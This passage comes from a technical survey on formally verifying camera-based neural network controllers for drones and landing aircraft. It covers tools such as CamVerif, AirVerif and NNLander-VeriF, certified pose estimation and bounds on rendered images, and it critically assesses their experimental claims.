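CamVerif confirms collisions by checking that every state follows the path. The network chooses one of a few directions for each image, and a region of positions then moves as a block in that direction. If bounds on the network's output show that only one direction is possible in every region along a path, all positions in the starting region follow it, and a collision at the end is real. Otherwise the tool takes the positions that would collide and moves them back along the path to the last region where several directions were possible. It recomputes the bounds for this smaller set and acts on the result:

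- If the network can never choose the direction of the path, the tool discards the set.
- If it can only choose that direction, the tool continues backwards towards the start.
- If several directions remain possible, the tool cuts the set into smaller pieces and checks each one.

The collision is confirmed if the tool can trace any piece to the start, and spurious if the tool discards every piece.

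This can take far longer than the initial search. In one simple scene whose objects had 39 edges in total, CamVerif found three spurious collisions and needed 240 pieces to rule them out. That run took a little over three hours, compared with 204 seconds for a run in a scene with 36 edges and no spurious collisions. Only two of the 28 runs that finished had spurious collisions, though.

### Loose bounds and lack of time

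A verdict of "undecided" can mean either that the verifier finished its computation with bounds too loose to exclude a failure, or that it ran out of time. Published tables often put both outcomes in one column.

Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues stopped five of their CamVerif runs after 20 hours without a verdict. In a street scene, the tool had examined 550 regions and found no spurious collisions, so time was the obstacle. In a scene with pine trees, it had found two and split the space into 513 pieces to deal with them, so loose bounds had used up part of the time. CamVerif had proved both scenes safe for a target 6.5 m away, in about three hours and one hour respectively. The undecided runs used the same starting region with a target 25.5 m away.

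Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues prove that their algorithm is complete for their model, which has a fixed camera direction, finitely many choices for the network and some forward progress at every step. Completeness guarantees that the tool will eventually return a verdict, but that verdict may be "unsafe". It therefore doesn't support their conclusion that, with enough time, the tool could prove all the scenes in their experiments safe, because five runs did not finish and any of them might have ended in "unsafe".

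Akinwande and colleagues separate the two causes. On a braking task with colour images, their procedure left 1,825 of 10,000 cells undecided. It had not yet analysed 1,822 of these, and had analysed the other three without a result. It would therefore be wrong to treat all 1,825 as cells the method found difficult, or as likely failures of the vehicle.

A verifier that runs out of time needs more computing power, a faster method, or a smaller problem, such as a shorter horizon. Running the same computation for longer does not tighten loose bounds, which need smaller cells, a more precise network verifier, or an analysis that tracks how quantities depend on each other across steps. These changes add computation, so the verifier can then run out of time. No proof can succeed if the system is unsafe, so it makes sense to look for a failing run before increasing precision.

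Clarke, Fehnker and colleagues also suggest redesigning the system if the over-approximation is tight and an alarm still can't be removed. In that case, they argue, the reachable states probably come very close to the unsafe ones, and it may be better to widen the margin than to keep working on the proof. This is sensible for the car and the canal, where the equations of motion allow tight bounds. The argument is weaker for a camera system, where an alarm may remain only because the bounds on the network are loose, even if the vehicle stays far from danger. A wider margin may still make the proof succeed, but the alarm is poor evidence that the vehicle needed one.

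### Treating everything unproved as unsafe

Treating every state without a proof as unsafe is justified when setting operating limits. Suppose the faulty one-pixel vehicle may start only in cells that are proved safe. With cells of width 0.5, it may start in [0, 0.5) but not in [0.5, 1). This needlessly excludes starts from 0.8 up, which makes the vehicle less useful but puts nobody at risk. However, the policy requires a way to know that the vehicle is inside the permitted region, and the camera under test is a poor choice for that.

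For the same reason, one failing state can make a whole cell count as unsafe. A cell can be proved safe only if every run from it is safe, so one failing run rules out a proof. Akinwande and colleagues mark an entire cell unsafe once they confirm one failing run from it, while acknowledging that it may contain safe states. This keeps the region they report as verified inside the true safe set.

Smaller cells leave fewer safe starts unproven, but some mixed cells usually remain along the border between safe and failing starts. For the faulty vehicle, this border is at 0.8, and repeated halving of [0, 1) never produces a cell that ends exactly there. In two dimensions, a straight border across a grid of 100 × 100 cells typically crosses 100 to 200 of them, or 1 to 2 percent.

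A system can be safe even when a verifier cannot prove it. For example, the verifier cannot prove that the one-pixel vehicle whose pixel switches at 1.5 is safe using cells of width 1, but it can using cells of width 0.5. On an emergency-braking benchmark, Akinwande and colleagues revisited 3,868 cells that an earlier verifier had left undecided and found a failing run in only one more cell.

The share of unproved cells is also a bad estimate of how often a system fails. For the faulty vehicle, cells of width 1 leave all starting states unproved, cells of width 0.5 leave half of them, and cells of width 0.1 leave 30 percent, which is the exact share of starting states that fail. Even this exact share is not a failure rate, because the vehicle may start in some states more often than in others. If it nearly always starts close to 0.2, it will almost never fail, but if it usually starts near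 0.7, it will fail most of the time. Calculating a failure rate requires data on how often each starting state and each light or weather condition occurs, which neither the graph nor the list of verdicts contains.

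## How can a camera be written as equations that a verifier can use?

For a simple scene, geometry gives the missing function h. This function takes the camera's position and computes where each corner of the scene appears in the picture, using a formula short enough for a verifier to work with.

### The pinhole camera

In a pinhole camera, light from each point of the scene travels in a straight line through a tiny hole and lands on a flat image plane. The distance l from the hole to the plane is the focal length. Take a point at lateral offset x from the camera's axis and depth z in front of the hole. The triangles on the two sides of the hole have the same angles, so the point lands at distance

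l · x / z

from the centre of the image. The same formula with height in place of x gives the vertical position. Dividing by the pixel width and rounding down gives the pixel.

Suppose the camera has a focal length of 8 mm and 640 × 480 pixels, each 15 micrometres wide. A corner of the runway is 20 m to the right of the camera, 100 m below it and 400 m ahead. Its image is 8 × 20/400 = 0.4 mm, or 26.67 pixels, to the right of the centre. The centre is 320 pixels from the left edge, so the corner appears at 346.67, which is in column 346, counting from 0. Vertically, its image is 8 × 100/400 = 2 mm, or 133.33 pixels, below the centre. The centre is 240 pixels from the top edge, so the corner appears at 373.33, which is in row 373.

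Rounding loses information, since the corner stays in column 346 at every distance from about 395 to 410 m, and in row 373 from about 398 to 401 m. Rounding also makes the pixel coordinates jump, and dividing by z makes the formula curved. Neither the jumps nor the curvature suits a neural network verifier, which works best on networks built from linear operations and ReLUs.

### A runway made of two lines

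*NNLander-VeriF*, by Santa Cruz and Shoukry, avoids most of this for an aircraft that uses a camera to land. Its scene consists of two line segments, the left and right edges of a runway 40 m wide and 3,000 m long. The image is 16 × 16 pixels, and each pixel is 1 if one of the lines passes through it and 0 otherwise. At that resolution, from 400 m away, the camera in the example above would put the two near corners of the runway in neighbouring columns.

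The aircraft's state consists of its lateral offset x, height y, distance z along the runway and pitch θ, the angle of the nose up or down. The aircraft doesn't move sideways in the experiment, so only y, z and θ vary. It flies at 25 m/s, and every 0.1 seconds the controller sets the rate u at which the pitch changes. The controller is a ReLU network with two layers of 128 neurons, which Santa Cruz and Shoukry trained to imitate recorded landings.

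A ReLU network can only compute functions made of flat pieces, so it can't divide by z or take the cosine of the pitch. Santa Cruz and Shoukry therefore move these operations out of the network with a change of coordinates. They describe the aircraft by where the two ends of a runway edge appear on the image plane before rounding. For an edge at lateral position L with length r, whose near end is at distance zero, the near end appears at (ζ₁, ζ₂) and the far end at (ζ₃, ζ₄):

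ζ₁ = a (L + x)/z + c

ζ₂ = −a y/z + c

ζ₃ = a (L + x)/(r cos θ + z) + c

ζ₄ = −a (r sin θ + y)/(r cos θ + z) + c

Here a is the focal length in pixel widths and c is half the image width in pixels. A fifth coordinate, ζ₅ = ζ₁ζ₄ − ζ₂ζ₃, supplies a product that the network must use but can't compute. Santa Cruz and Shoukry state that the change of coordinates is reversible, though they omit the proof. Reversibility means that a requirement proved in the new coordinates also holds in the old ones.

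The first two formulas don't contain θ, which would be correct if y and z measured the position of the runway's near end along the camera's own axes. But the paper defines them as altitude and distance along the runway, and its equations of motion use them that way. The model therefore leaves out the way the near end of the runway moves down the picture when an aircraft raises its nose.

### Drawing the lines with ReLUs

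To decide whether a pixel is lit, the camera network tests whether the runway line crosses any of the pixel's four edges. Two segments cross when the ends of each lie on opposite sides of the other. For a pixel edge from A to B, the side on which the near end of the runway line lies is the sign of

O₁ = ζ₁(A_y − B_y) + ζ₂(B_x − A_x) + A_xB_y − A_yB_x

A similar number, O₂, gives the side that the far end is on, and O₃ and O₄ give the side of the runway line that A and B are each on. The positions of A and B are constants, so all four numbers are linear in ζ₁ to ζ₅. Their coefficients become the weights of the network's first layer.

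Three identities do the rest:

- |a| + |b| − |a + b| is zero if a and b have the same sign and positive if they have opposite signs.
- |a| = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a).
- min{a, b} = (a + b)/2 − |a − b|/2.

The first identity compares O₁ with O₂ and O₃ with O₄. The smaller of the two results is positive only when both pairs have opposite signs, which means the segments cross. The network needs no training because the geometry fixes every weight.

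Each pixel needs 68 ReLUs per runway line. A 16 × 16 image therefore needs 17,408 ReLUs per line, or 34,816 for both lines, while the controller has 256 neurons. A 640 × 480 image would need about 21 million ReLUs per line.

This network can't exactly reproduce the pinhole camera's images, although Santa Cruz and Shoukry state that it does. The output of a ReLU network changes continuously with its input, while a black-and-white pixel jumps between 0 and 1. For example, suppose the left edge of a pixel runs from (2, 0) to (2, 1) and the runway line runs horizontally from (1, 0.5) to the right. If the line ends at 1.8, before the pixel, the test for this edge gives 0. If it ends at 2.02, the test gives 0.04, and if it ends at 2.9, the test gives 1.8. The pinhole camera would record 0, 1 and 1. The controller in the model therefore receives graded values, and a proof about it applies to a true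 black-and-white camera only if somebody also bounds the effect of this difference. Santa Cruz and Shoukry partly acknowledge this in their conclusion, where they list as a limitation that a function made of flat pieces may not capture realistic image formation exactly.

Feeding the camera network's output into the controller gives one larger network N, which maps the coordinates ζ to the control action u, with the images as an intermediate layer.

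### One query per cell

With the camera inside the network, state-space abstraction can proceed much as it does for a controller that reads the state. Santa Cruz and Shoukry let ζ₁, ζ₂ and ζ₃ each range from 0 to 16 and divide this space into 16³ = 4,096 cubes of side 1. As in the general method for grids, they draw arrows from each cell to every cell within a distance δ of its centre's next state. The distance has two parts:

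δ = β(ε, τ) + γ(μ, τ)

The function β bounds how far apart two aircraft can be after one time step τ if they start within a cell of size ε. The function γ bounds the extra separation when their control actions differ by at most μ. Both follow from the equations of motion.

The difficulty is μ, the largest difference between the action at the centre of a cell and the action anywhere else in it. Santa Cruz and Shoukry expected the bounds from existing tools to be too loose, so they work backwards. They choose a small μ, build the graph and search it for failures, then repeat with larger values to find the largest one that the requirement tolerates, μ_max. A neural network verifier then has to settle one question for each cell i with centre cᵢ:

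Is |N(ζ) − N(cᵢ)| ≤ μ_max for every ζ in the cell?

This has the same form as the local robustness check for a single image, but its inputs range over aircraft states instead of arbitrary pixel noise. If the bound holds in every cell, the graph contains every run of the model. The method needs 4,096 queries, one per cell. Checking every pair of cells, as in the basic version of Sun and colleagues' method for the laser scanner, would need almost 17 million.

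### What the landing experiment covers

In the experiment, the aircraft must never reach an unsafe region given by a single state, at distance 800 m, height 200 m and pitch 1 radian (about 57°). Santa Cruz and Shoukry tried seven values of μ from 0.1 to 1.1 and settled on 1.1 radians per second. Building and searching the graph took 2,000 seconds for the smallest value and 7,000 for the largest, because a larger μ adds arrows.

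The verifier PeregriNN then took 76 seconds per cell on average. At that rate, all 4,096 cells would take about 86 hours. The paper plots running times for 100 random cells and for cells 1 to 500, together at most 15 percent of the grid. It reports that the network satisfies the requirement, but doesn't say whether the verifier checked the remaining cells.

The graph search covered 20 steps, which is two seconds of flight or 50 m, while the landing illustrated in the paper takes about 1,000 steps. A 20-step search can still be informative if it starts from every cell the aircraft might occupy, but the paper doesn't specify the starting cells. The paper also formulates a liveness requirement, which is that the aircraft should eventually reach height zero with level pitch. The experiment doesn't test this, so there is no result for the "reach" half of the reach-avoid property.

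The published formulas give a β of about 2.7 for a cube of side 1, measured from its centre, and a γ of about 2.6 for μ = 1.1. If these are cell widths, each cell has arrows to cells as far as five away in every direction, and a path can cross the whole grid in three or four steps. A search over 20 steps should then reach an unsafe cell in the grid from almost any start. The paper doesn't address this. The formulas may use the original coordinates, in metres and radians, while the grid uses pixels, but then the conversion needs its own bound.

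### What its "unsafe" verdict means

The definitions in *NNLander-VeriF* bear out the warning by Habeeb and colleagues about its "unsafe" verdict. The algorithm returns "unsafe" when the verifier finds a state in some cell where the control action differs from the action at the centre by more than μ_max. This doesn't show that any run reaches the unsafe state:

- The aircraft may never enter that cell.
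- The larger action may steer it away from danger.
- A cell far from the unsafe state could tolerate a larger difference, but μ_max is the same for all cells.
- Even if the graph does contain a failing path, β and γ assume the worst case, so the path may be spurious.

The algorithm has no step that traces a failure back to a concrete run, so it can't confirm one. Santa Cruz and Shoukry themselves call it "sound but not complete", and their main proposition claims only that the system satisfies a requirement if the graph does. In the terms used here, their "unsafe" means undecided. (As printed, the algorithm also overwrites its verdict after every cell and so returns the result for the last one. This looks like a slip, because the text requires every cell to pass.)

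The model doesn't account for image noise, which Santa Cruz and Shoukry list as a limitation. The camera network can't generate an image with even one stray lit pixel, or with a road beside the runway, so the proof doesn't apply to such images.

### Certifying the estimate instead of the landing

Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2023), in *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis*, use the same camera network to deal with cluttered images. Their aim is to bound the error of a state estimate computed from one image. The method again divides the pixel coordinates of the runway's ends into cells, this time with radius δ in each coordinate, and processes an image in four steps:

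1. For each cell, a mask keeps only the pixels that the runway could light from somewhere in that cell. Reachability analysis of the camera network computes the masks in advance.
2. A second filter checks whether the remaining pixels form a line whose angle and position are possible from that cell.
3. The cell that passes both filters gives a set of possible states, and its mask removes the clutter from the image.
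4. An ordinary trained network estimates the state from the cleaned image. If the estimate lies in the set, it stands. Otherwise the centre of the set replaces it.

The final estimate is therefore in the same cell as the true state, whatever the trained network does. Two points in a cell differ by at most 2δ in each of the four coordinates, so the straight-line distance between them is at most √4 · 2δ = 4δ. Converting pixel coordinates back to aircraft states can stretch this distance by some factor, at most L_h, which gives

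error ≤ 4 L_h δ

L_h is large when the runway is far away, because a small shift in the image then corresponds to a large change in position. In the pinhole example, one row of pixels covered about 3 m of distance and one column about 15 m.

The theorem applies only if the clutter does not look like a runway and does not touch any pixel that the runway could light from the true cell. A second runway in view could violate the first condition, and a vehicle on the edge of the runway could violate the second.

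Santa Cruz and Shoukry tested the filter on a model runway 20 cm wide and 30 cm long. They used a 640 × 480 event-based camera, whose pixels respond to changes in brightness and so pick out edges. Preparing the filters took about nine hours for 27 regions, which covered only heights from 0.8 to 1 m, distances from 1.6 to 1.8 m, and pitch angles from 0.5 to 0.7 radians. They recorded 1,320 images and report errors for two, 0.0777 and 0.045, both below the bound. They picked the region with the smallest mismatch, but the theorem assumes an exact match, so the proof doesn't strictly cover an image whose best match is imperfect.

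This guarantee concerns a single image and doesn't involve the controller or the dynamics. An aircraft with an accurate position estimate can still land badly if its controller is poor. But the result doesn't depend on a particular controller or time horizon, and it allows for objects other than the runway. A closed-loop proof could use the error bound to define the range of inputs to a state-based controller.

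### Work from 2025 and 2026

Research on certified estimates has since moved towards more realistic cameras. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026), by Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, continues the work on cleaning noisy images with a camera network. In *Perception with Guarantees* (2026), Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff point out that neither this method nor the 2023 filter handles a camera's full pose (three position coordinates and three angles). Their own method handles the full pose for a flat target of known shape, such as a runway marking.

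The method divides the space of poses into boxes in advance. For each box, it computes an image that lights every pixel the target could light from some pose in the box. When a photograph arrives, the method discards each box whose image doesn't contain all of the photograph's lit pixels. In the remaining boxes, each corner of the target must lie in a lit pixel within the range computed for that corner. This gives linear constraints on the pose, which shrink the boxes. The resulting set contains the true pose.

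Ladner and colleagues tested three runway markings on simulated 200 × 200 images from 100 random poses:

| Marking | Boxes | Boxes left after filtering | Seconds per image | Share of pose space left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number 30 | 5,979 | 41.6 | 2.8 | 0.16% |
| Letter R | 3,966 | 28.5 | 2.1 | 0.30% |
| Stripes | 1,405 | 30.8 | 2.1 | 0.64% |

The last three columns are averages. The computed set contained the true pose every time. But because the pose has six dimensions, a box that holds only 0.16 percent of the volume still spans about a third of each dimension's range if all six are reduced equally. The estimates were tighter close to the runway, where small changes in pose alter the image more.

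They also took 138 images of a road sign with a real event-based camera. The computed set contained the true pose for every image and covered 5.5 percent of the pose space on average, or 1.2 percent after basic noise removal. For these images, they assumed that noise affects at most 1 percent of the pixels, a limit they chose from observation, and that it never darkens the edges of the target. The guarantee for a new image depends on both assumptions and on the target being clearly visible, which bad weather can prevent.

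*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) returns to closed-loop verification. Its method splits a scene into objects, applies a separate geometric transformation to each, and blends them back into one image, with linear upper and lower bounds on every pixel. Existing neural network verifiers can use these bounds to compute an over-approximation of the reachable states. The test problems are CartPole, Pendulum and Acrobot, which are standard simulated tasks of balancing or swinging up rods. The image bounds come from geometry, but the method also uses learned models of perception and dynamics, so its guarantees hold for the real system only to the extent that those models are accurate.

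## How can space be divided according to what the camera sees?

So far, someone has had to choose the width of the cells. The verifier can instead divide space where the camera's image changes, because a digital camera records only finitely many different images and nearby positions often give the same one. For the one-pixel vehicle, the image changes only at the offset where the pixel switches, so the verifier cuts the reachable set only there. If the pixel switches at 1.5, the starting set [0, 1) moves to [1, 2), which the cut splits into [1, 1.5) and [1.5, 2). These move to [2, 2.5) and [0.5, 1) respectively. The next steps lead only to positions the search has already covered, so the vehicle is safe. If the pixel switches at 1.8, the dark part [1, 1.8) moves to [2, 2.8), so the vehicle is unsafe. Each piece contains only positions the vehicle can really reach, so no spurious counterexamples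 arise.

### The region that belongs to one image

Habeeb and colleagues extended this idea to three-dimensional scenes in 2023 with a tool called AirVerif. Their scenes consist of coloured triangles, and the camera always looks in the negative z direction. If the camera is at (x_p, y_p, z_p), the pinhole formula places a triangle corner at (x₀, y₀, z₀) in pixel column

a = ⌊ l (x₀ − x_p) / (w (z_p − z₀)) ⌋

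where l is the focal length, w is the width of a pixel, and the brackets mean rounding down. Columns count from the centre of the image. The corner stays in column a as long as the number inside the brackets is at least a and less than a + 1. Solving for the camera's position gives

x₀ − (a + 1)(w/l)(z_p − z₀) < x_p ≤ x₀ − a (w/l)(z_p − z₀)

This is an interval of width (w/l)(z_p − z₀). The camera in their experiments has a focal length of 35 mm and pixels about 0.51 mm wide, so for a corner 20 m ahead the interval is 29 cm wide. For example, take a triangle 20 m ahead whose corners lie at −1 m, 1 m and 2 m to the side, and a camera at x_p = 0:

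| Corner | Column | Camera positions that keep it there |
|---|---|---|
| −1 m | −4 | −12.3 to 17.0 cm |
| 1 m | 3 | −17.0 to 12.3 cm |
| 2 m | 6 | −4.7 to 24.5 cm |

All three corners stay in the same pixel columns while the camera's horizontal position is between −4.7 and 12.3 cm. The rows give a similar interval for the camera's height, so at a fixed distance the image-invariant region is a rectangle. The rectangle shrinks as the camera approaches the triangle, which makes the full region a pyramid with its top cut off. Multiplying the inequalities by z_p − z₀ makes them linear in the camera's coordinates, so software for polyhedra can represent the region exactly.

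The modelled camera moves each projected corner to the top-left corner of its pixel, then colours every pixel whose centre lies inside the resulting triangle. The image therefore depends only on which pixels contain the projected corners. In a real camera, each pixel averages the light that falls on it, so a small shift in the side of an object can change a pixel's colour even when every projected corner stays in the same pixel.

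In a scene with many triangles, these inequalities must hold for every corner in the field of view. If an object extends beyond the edge of the image, the points where its sides cross that edge must also stay in the same pixels. Where triangles overlap, the nearest one determines the colour. The conditions also cover corners hidden behind other objects, so a computed region can be smaller than the set of positions that share its image. These smaller regions make the search slower but don't affect its correctness.

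More corners mean smaller regions. In a scene with 100 corners, all about 20 m away, roughly three or four column boundaries and four or five row boundaries cross a square 1 cm wide and cut it into about 25 rectangles. With 10,000 corners, the same estimate gives about 160,000 rectangles.

### AirVerif's search

Every position in an image-invariant region produces the same image, so running the network once, on the image from any one position, gives its command for the whole region. Unlike the method for the laser scanner, this does not require a solver or neural network verifier to analyze the network, so the network's size and type hardly matter.

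AirVerif's basic algorithm, CheckSafety, starts with the whole starting region and works as follows:

1. Divide the current region into image-invariant regions. A solver finds a position in the region, a polyhedron library computes the image-invariant region around it, and the solver then looks for a position outside the regions found so far. This continues until there are no positions left.
2. For each of these regions, run the network on its image and shift the whole region by the resulting command for one time step.
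3. Compute the space that the region sweeps through during the step. If this touches a triangle, return "unsafe".
4. Remove the part of the shifted region that has reached the target, and repeat from step 1 with the rest.

If nothing remains to explore, the algorithm returns "safe". Step 3 checks the whole movement, so the algorithm cannot miss a thin wall that the system crosses between two sampling instants.

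Habeeb and colleagues prove that CheckSafety returns "safe" if every run from the starting region reaches the target without a collision, and "unsafe" otherwise.

- **The search ends.** Every step brings the vehicle closer to the target by at least a fixed distance, so no run can go on forever, and each region splits into finitely many pieces.
- **It misses no collision.** The positions along any colliding run lie in a sequence of regions that the algorithm explores, so it finds the collision.
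- **It reports no false collision.** Each region moves as a block under the one command that applies to it, so it contains only positions that some run from the starting region reaches.

An ordinary over-approximation lacks the last property, and here the property depends on strong assumptions. The camera must keep its direction, the scene must not change, and the vehicle must always make some progress towards the target, which is everything beyond a plane. The vehicle must also be a single point without inertia, whose velocity depends only on the latest command.

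Habeeb and colleagues discuss relaxing some of these assumptions. Letting the camera turn would add three angles to the state. For more complicated dynamics, they suggest over-approximating the next region and dividing that into image-invariant regions, though an "unsafe" verdict would then need confirmation.

### Moving regions in groups

CheckSafety follows each region separately, and every step can split a region again, so the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Many different images lead to the same command, so a second algorithm, AbstractCheckSafety, groups regions that share a command. It replaces each group with its convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the group's regions, then shifts the hull and divides the result into image-invariant regions again.

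The hull is an over-approximation. If two regions produce "left" and a region between them produces "straight", the hull of the outer two includes the middle one, so the analysis applies "left" to it as well. A collision that results from this may be spurious.

The algorithm therefore checks each collision backwards. It finds the individual regions in the group that collide and keeps only the colliding part of each. It moves that part back by the previous command and intersects it with each region in the previous group. If some part remains after every step back to the starting region, the collision is real. If every intersection is empty, the collision is spurious and the search continues. Because the backward check uses the individual regions instead of the hulls, both verdicts are exact again. The algorithm still has to compute every image-invariant region inside each hull, so grouping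 reduces the number of pieces to follow but not the computation needed for each division.

### The drone experiments

Habeeb and colleagues tested both algorithms on a model of a Parrot Bebop 2 quadcopter that follows roads. The real drone takes an image about every 33 milliseconds. A network with three convolutional and two fully connected layers maps a 49 × 49-pixel colour image to one of three commands: turn left, go straight or turn right. Other researchers had flown this drone successfully along several roads. In the model, a turn moves the drone at 30° to the road while the camera keeps facing ahead.

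The scenes contained a road and tree-like obstacles and had between 36 and 786 edges. Most starting regions were cubes with 1 cm sides, and the target began 9.5 m ahead. CheckSafety had a 30-minute limit, while the grouped algorithm had no overall time limit.

| Edges | CheckSafety | Grouped algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | safe, 54 s | safe, 2 min 58 s |
| 66 | time-out after 86 paths | safe, 4 min |
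| 78 | collision, 5 min 34 s | collision, 1 min 3 s |
| 313 | time-out after 38 paths | safe, 40 min 9 s |
| 636 | time-out after 15 paths | safe, 27 min 38 s |

In the 18 tests, CheckSafety proved two safe, found a collision in seven and timed out in nine. The grouped algorithm found the same seven collisions and returned "safe" for the other 11. CheckSafety often found collisions faster because it can follow one image to the target straight away, while the grouped algorithm computes all the images in a region before moving on.

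The result for the largest scene covers less than the others. The solver could not list all the images visible from the 1 cm cube within its limit of three minutes per call, so Habeeb and colleagues divided the cube and reported "safe" for a piece with a quarter of its volume. They also used these regions in a separate search for as many collisions as possible.

### Interval images

The solver performed even worse on more realistic scenes than it had on the largest scene. In a scene of buildings with 5,187 edges, AirVerif took more than nine hours to compute 22 of the image-invariant regions in a single 1 cm cube, and more remained. Habeeb and colleagues' second tool, CamVerif, therefore computes one interval image for the whole cube instead of listing every image. This took three minutes in the same scene.

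An interval image stores a range of red, green and blue values for each pixel. It is sound for a region if every image from that region fits within these ranges. CamVerif computes it in three stages:

1. **One triangle at a time.** For each triangle, divide the cube into image-invariant regions as if nothing else were in the scene. This is fast because only a few boundaries matter.
2. **Colour and depth ranges.** Combine that triangle's images into a range of colours for each pixel and a range of distances from the camera. If the triangle misses the pixel in some images, include the background colour and an infinite distance.
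3. **Nearest triangles.** For each pixel, find the triangle with the smallest maximum distance. Discard every triangle that is always farther away than this, and combine the colours of the rest.

Stage 1 saves most of the computation. AirVerif has to overlay the boundaries from all the triangles, so the number of pieces grows roughly with the square of the number of boundaries, even at a fixed distance from the scene. In CamVerif, the total is only the sum of the pieces for each triangle.

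Habeeb and colleagues give an example with a red triangle in front of a green one on a white background. At one pixel, the red triangle is always visible at a distance of 10 to 10.5, and the green one is never closer than 20, so CamVerif discards the green triangle and finds that the pixel is exactly red. At another pixel, each triangle is visible in some images and absent in others. That pixel can be red, green or white, so the range for each of its three colour channels is 0 to 255. Together, these ranges include all 16.8 million colours, although only three are possible.

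The ranges can also include colours that the camera would never record at a given pixel. Suppose a wall covers a pixel in every image, and a tree in front of the wall covers the same pixel in only some of them. The tree's range includes the background colour because the tree doesn't always cover the pixel, and stage 3 keeps that colour even though the wall always hides the background.

The soundness proof considers any pixel in any real image from the region. The pixel's colour comes from the nearest triangle at that pixel. CamVerif discards a triangle only if another is always closer, so it cannot have discarded the nearest one, and the pixel's colour must be in the range. As printed, however, the procedure gives all of a triangle's pixels the colour of one corner, while the modelled camera blends the colours of all three. The theorem therefore requires each triangle to have a single colour.

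### How CamVerif reaches a verdict

CamVerif passes the interval image to α,β-CROWN, a neural network verifier. For each of the three commands, the verifier checks whether any image within the ranges could make the network choose that command. The answer is exact for the interval image, but some images within the ranges correspond to no position in the scene, so the result can include commands that the drone would never receive in that region.

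The tool moves the whole cube in every direction that remains possible and repeats the process. The cube never grows, because every position in it moves by the same amount, and this avoids the wrapping effect. All the over-approximation comes from following commands that the network would not give.

If a path collides with a triangle, CamVerif traces the colliding positions back towards the start and splits them where the command is uncertain. An interval image may stay too loose however small the pieces are, so the splitting could go on forever. After a fixed number of rounds, CamVerif therefore switches to image-invariant regions for the remaining pieces. This guarantees that every check ends, and Habeeb and colleagues use it to prove that CamVerif's verdicts are exact. Image-invariant regions take a lot of computation, but CamVerif uses them only for possible collisions that interval images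 cannot resolve.

### AirVerif and CamVerif compared

Habeeb and colleagues ran the grouped version of AirVerif and CamVerif on the same computer. They added larger road scenes and five warehouse scenes, in which a robot follows a yellow line on the floor. The table shows some of the results. The target was 6.5 m away in the scene with trees and 10.5 m away in the others.

| Scene | Edges | AirVerif | CamVerif | Cells | Commands ruled out |
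|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple road | 36 | 178 s | 204 s | 12 | 24 of 36 |
| Road with obstacles | 636 | 28 min | 4.8 h | 145 | 121 of 435 |
| Trees | 9,987 | no result | 39 min | 9 | 17 of 27 |
| Warehouse | 50,376 | no result | 36 h | 218 | 81 of 654 |
| London, first scene | 68,400 | no result | 3.4 days | 403 | 0 of 1,209 |
| London, second scene | 95,850 | no result | 3.2 days | 397 | 5 of 1,191 |

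CamVerif proved all six safe. According to the paper, it also finished on 11 larger scenes where AirVerif failed, although the paper's table shows a twelfth, with 786 edges. AirVerif was faster in 12 of the 15 tests that both tools completed, so interval images mainly help when there are too many image-invariant regions to list.

The number of cells affected the running time more than the number of edges did. The first London scene has 1,900 times as many edges as the simple road, but each cell took only about 43 times as long. The scene with trees took less time than the road with 636 edges because the tool had to examine only nine cells.

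In the first London scene, the network verifier ruled out no commands. CamVerif therefore followed all three directions from every cell and found no collision, which proves that no sequence of these commands causes a collision on that route. A controller that chose among them at random would also have passed. The second scene is almost the same, since the verifier ruled out only five commands. These runs show that the rendering method can handle large scenes, but they are weak evidence that it can verify a network's behaviour in them. On the simple road, the verifier left exactly one command in each cell, so that proof did depend on the network's behaviour.

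Retraining the network would mean rechecking most of the proofs. Habeeb's thesis, *Reasoning about Safety of Camera-Based Neural Network Controlled Systems*, also studies how to bound the difference between two networks' outputs on the same inputs, so that a safety proof for one version can carry over to the next.

### Starting regions and longer routes

Looser images can make even a small scene slow to verify. The scene with 39 edges that needed 240 refinement pieces took CamVerif just over three hours, while AirVerif proved it safe in 126 seconds. That proof covered a starting cube with sides of 1 cm. When Habeeb and colleagues enlarged the cube to 3 cm, CamVerif found a real collision after 63 minutes. Both verdicts can be correct because the larger cube includes starting positions that the first proof did not cover.

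A proof for a 1 cm cube is useful only if the drone can start with that precision. Covering a 10 cm cube would require 1,000 such proofs. At the table's run times, they would take about 57 hours for the simple road and more than nine years for the first London scene, unless the method worked on larger cubes or the runs shared cells.

Distance is another limit. All five routes of 25.5 m were still undecided after 20 hours. If the verifier rules out few commands, the number of cells grows roughly with the cube of the number of steps, even after merging paths that end in the same place, such as left then right and right then left. A 25.5 m route then has more than ten times as many cells as a 10.5 m route.

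The 10.5 m routes also involve few decisions. The simple road took 12 steps, or almost a metre per step. If each step lasted 33 milliseconds, the drone would be flying at about 95 km/h, which suggests that the experiments used longer steps than the real controller does.

### Scenes built from photographs

AirVerif and CamVerif need a scene made of triangles. Newer methods can reconstruct a scene from photographs as hundreds of thousands of soft, coloured blobs called Gaussian splats. A renderer projects the splats onto the image and blends their colours from front to back. As the camera moves, each splat's contribution to a pixel changes smoothly, so there are generally no image-invariant regions before the pixel values are rounded.

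Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Rendering*, compute bounds on the images instead. Their method takes a range of camera positions and angles and carries linear upper and lower bounds through every step of the renderer. This gives each pixel a range of colours, as in an interval image. The method also allows the camera to rotate, which CamVerif's does not, and it can vary the scene itself. In one test, the trees could shift by up to a metre.

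Blending is a difficult step to bound. If splat i has colour cᵢ and opacity aᵢ at a pixel, the pixel's colour is

Σᵢ cᵢ aᵢ Tᵢ

where Tᵢ is the product of (1 − aⱼ) over all splats j in front of splat i. Normally the renderer sorts the splats by depth first. When the camera's position is uncertain, the order may be uncertain too, and separate bounds for each place in the order can count the same splat twice.

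The NeurIPS version of the work gives an example with two white splats of opacity 0.8 and 0.5, at depths x and x + 1, where x can be anything from −1 to 1. The first splat is always in front, so the brightness is 0.8 + (1 − 0.8) × 0.5 = 0.9. But their depth ranges, [−1, 1] and [0, 2], overlap, so a method that uses only these ranges allows either splat to be in front. It then assigns both the front and back positions an opacity range of 0.5 to 0.8, which gives an upper bound on the brightness of 0.8 + (1 − 0.5) × 0.8 = 1.2, brighter than white.

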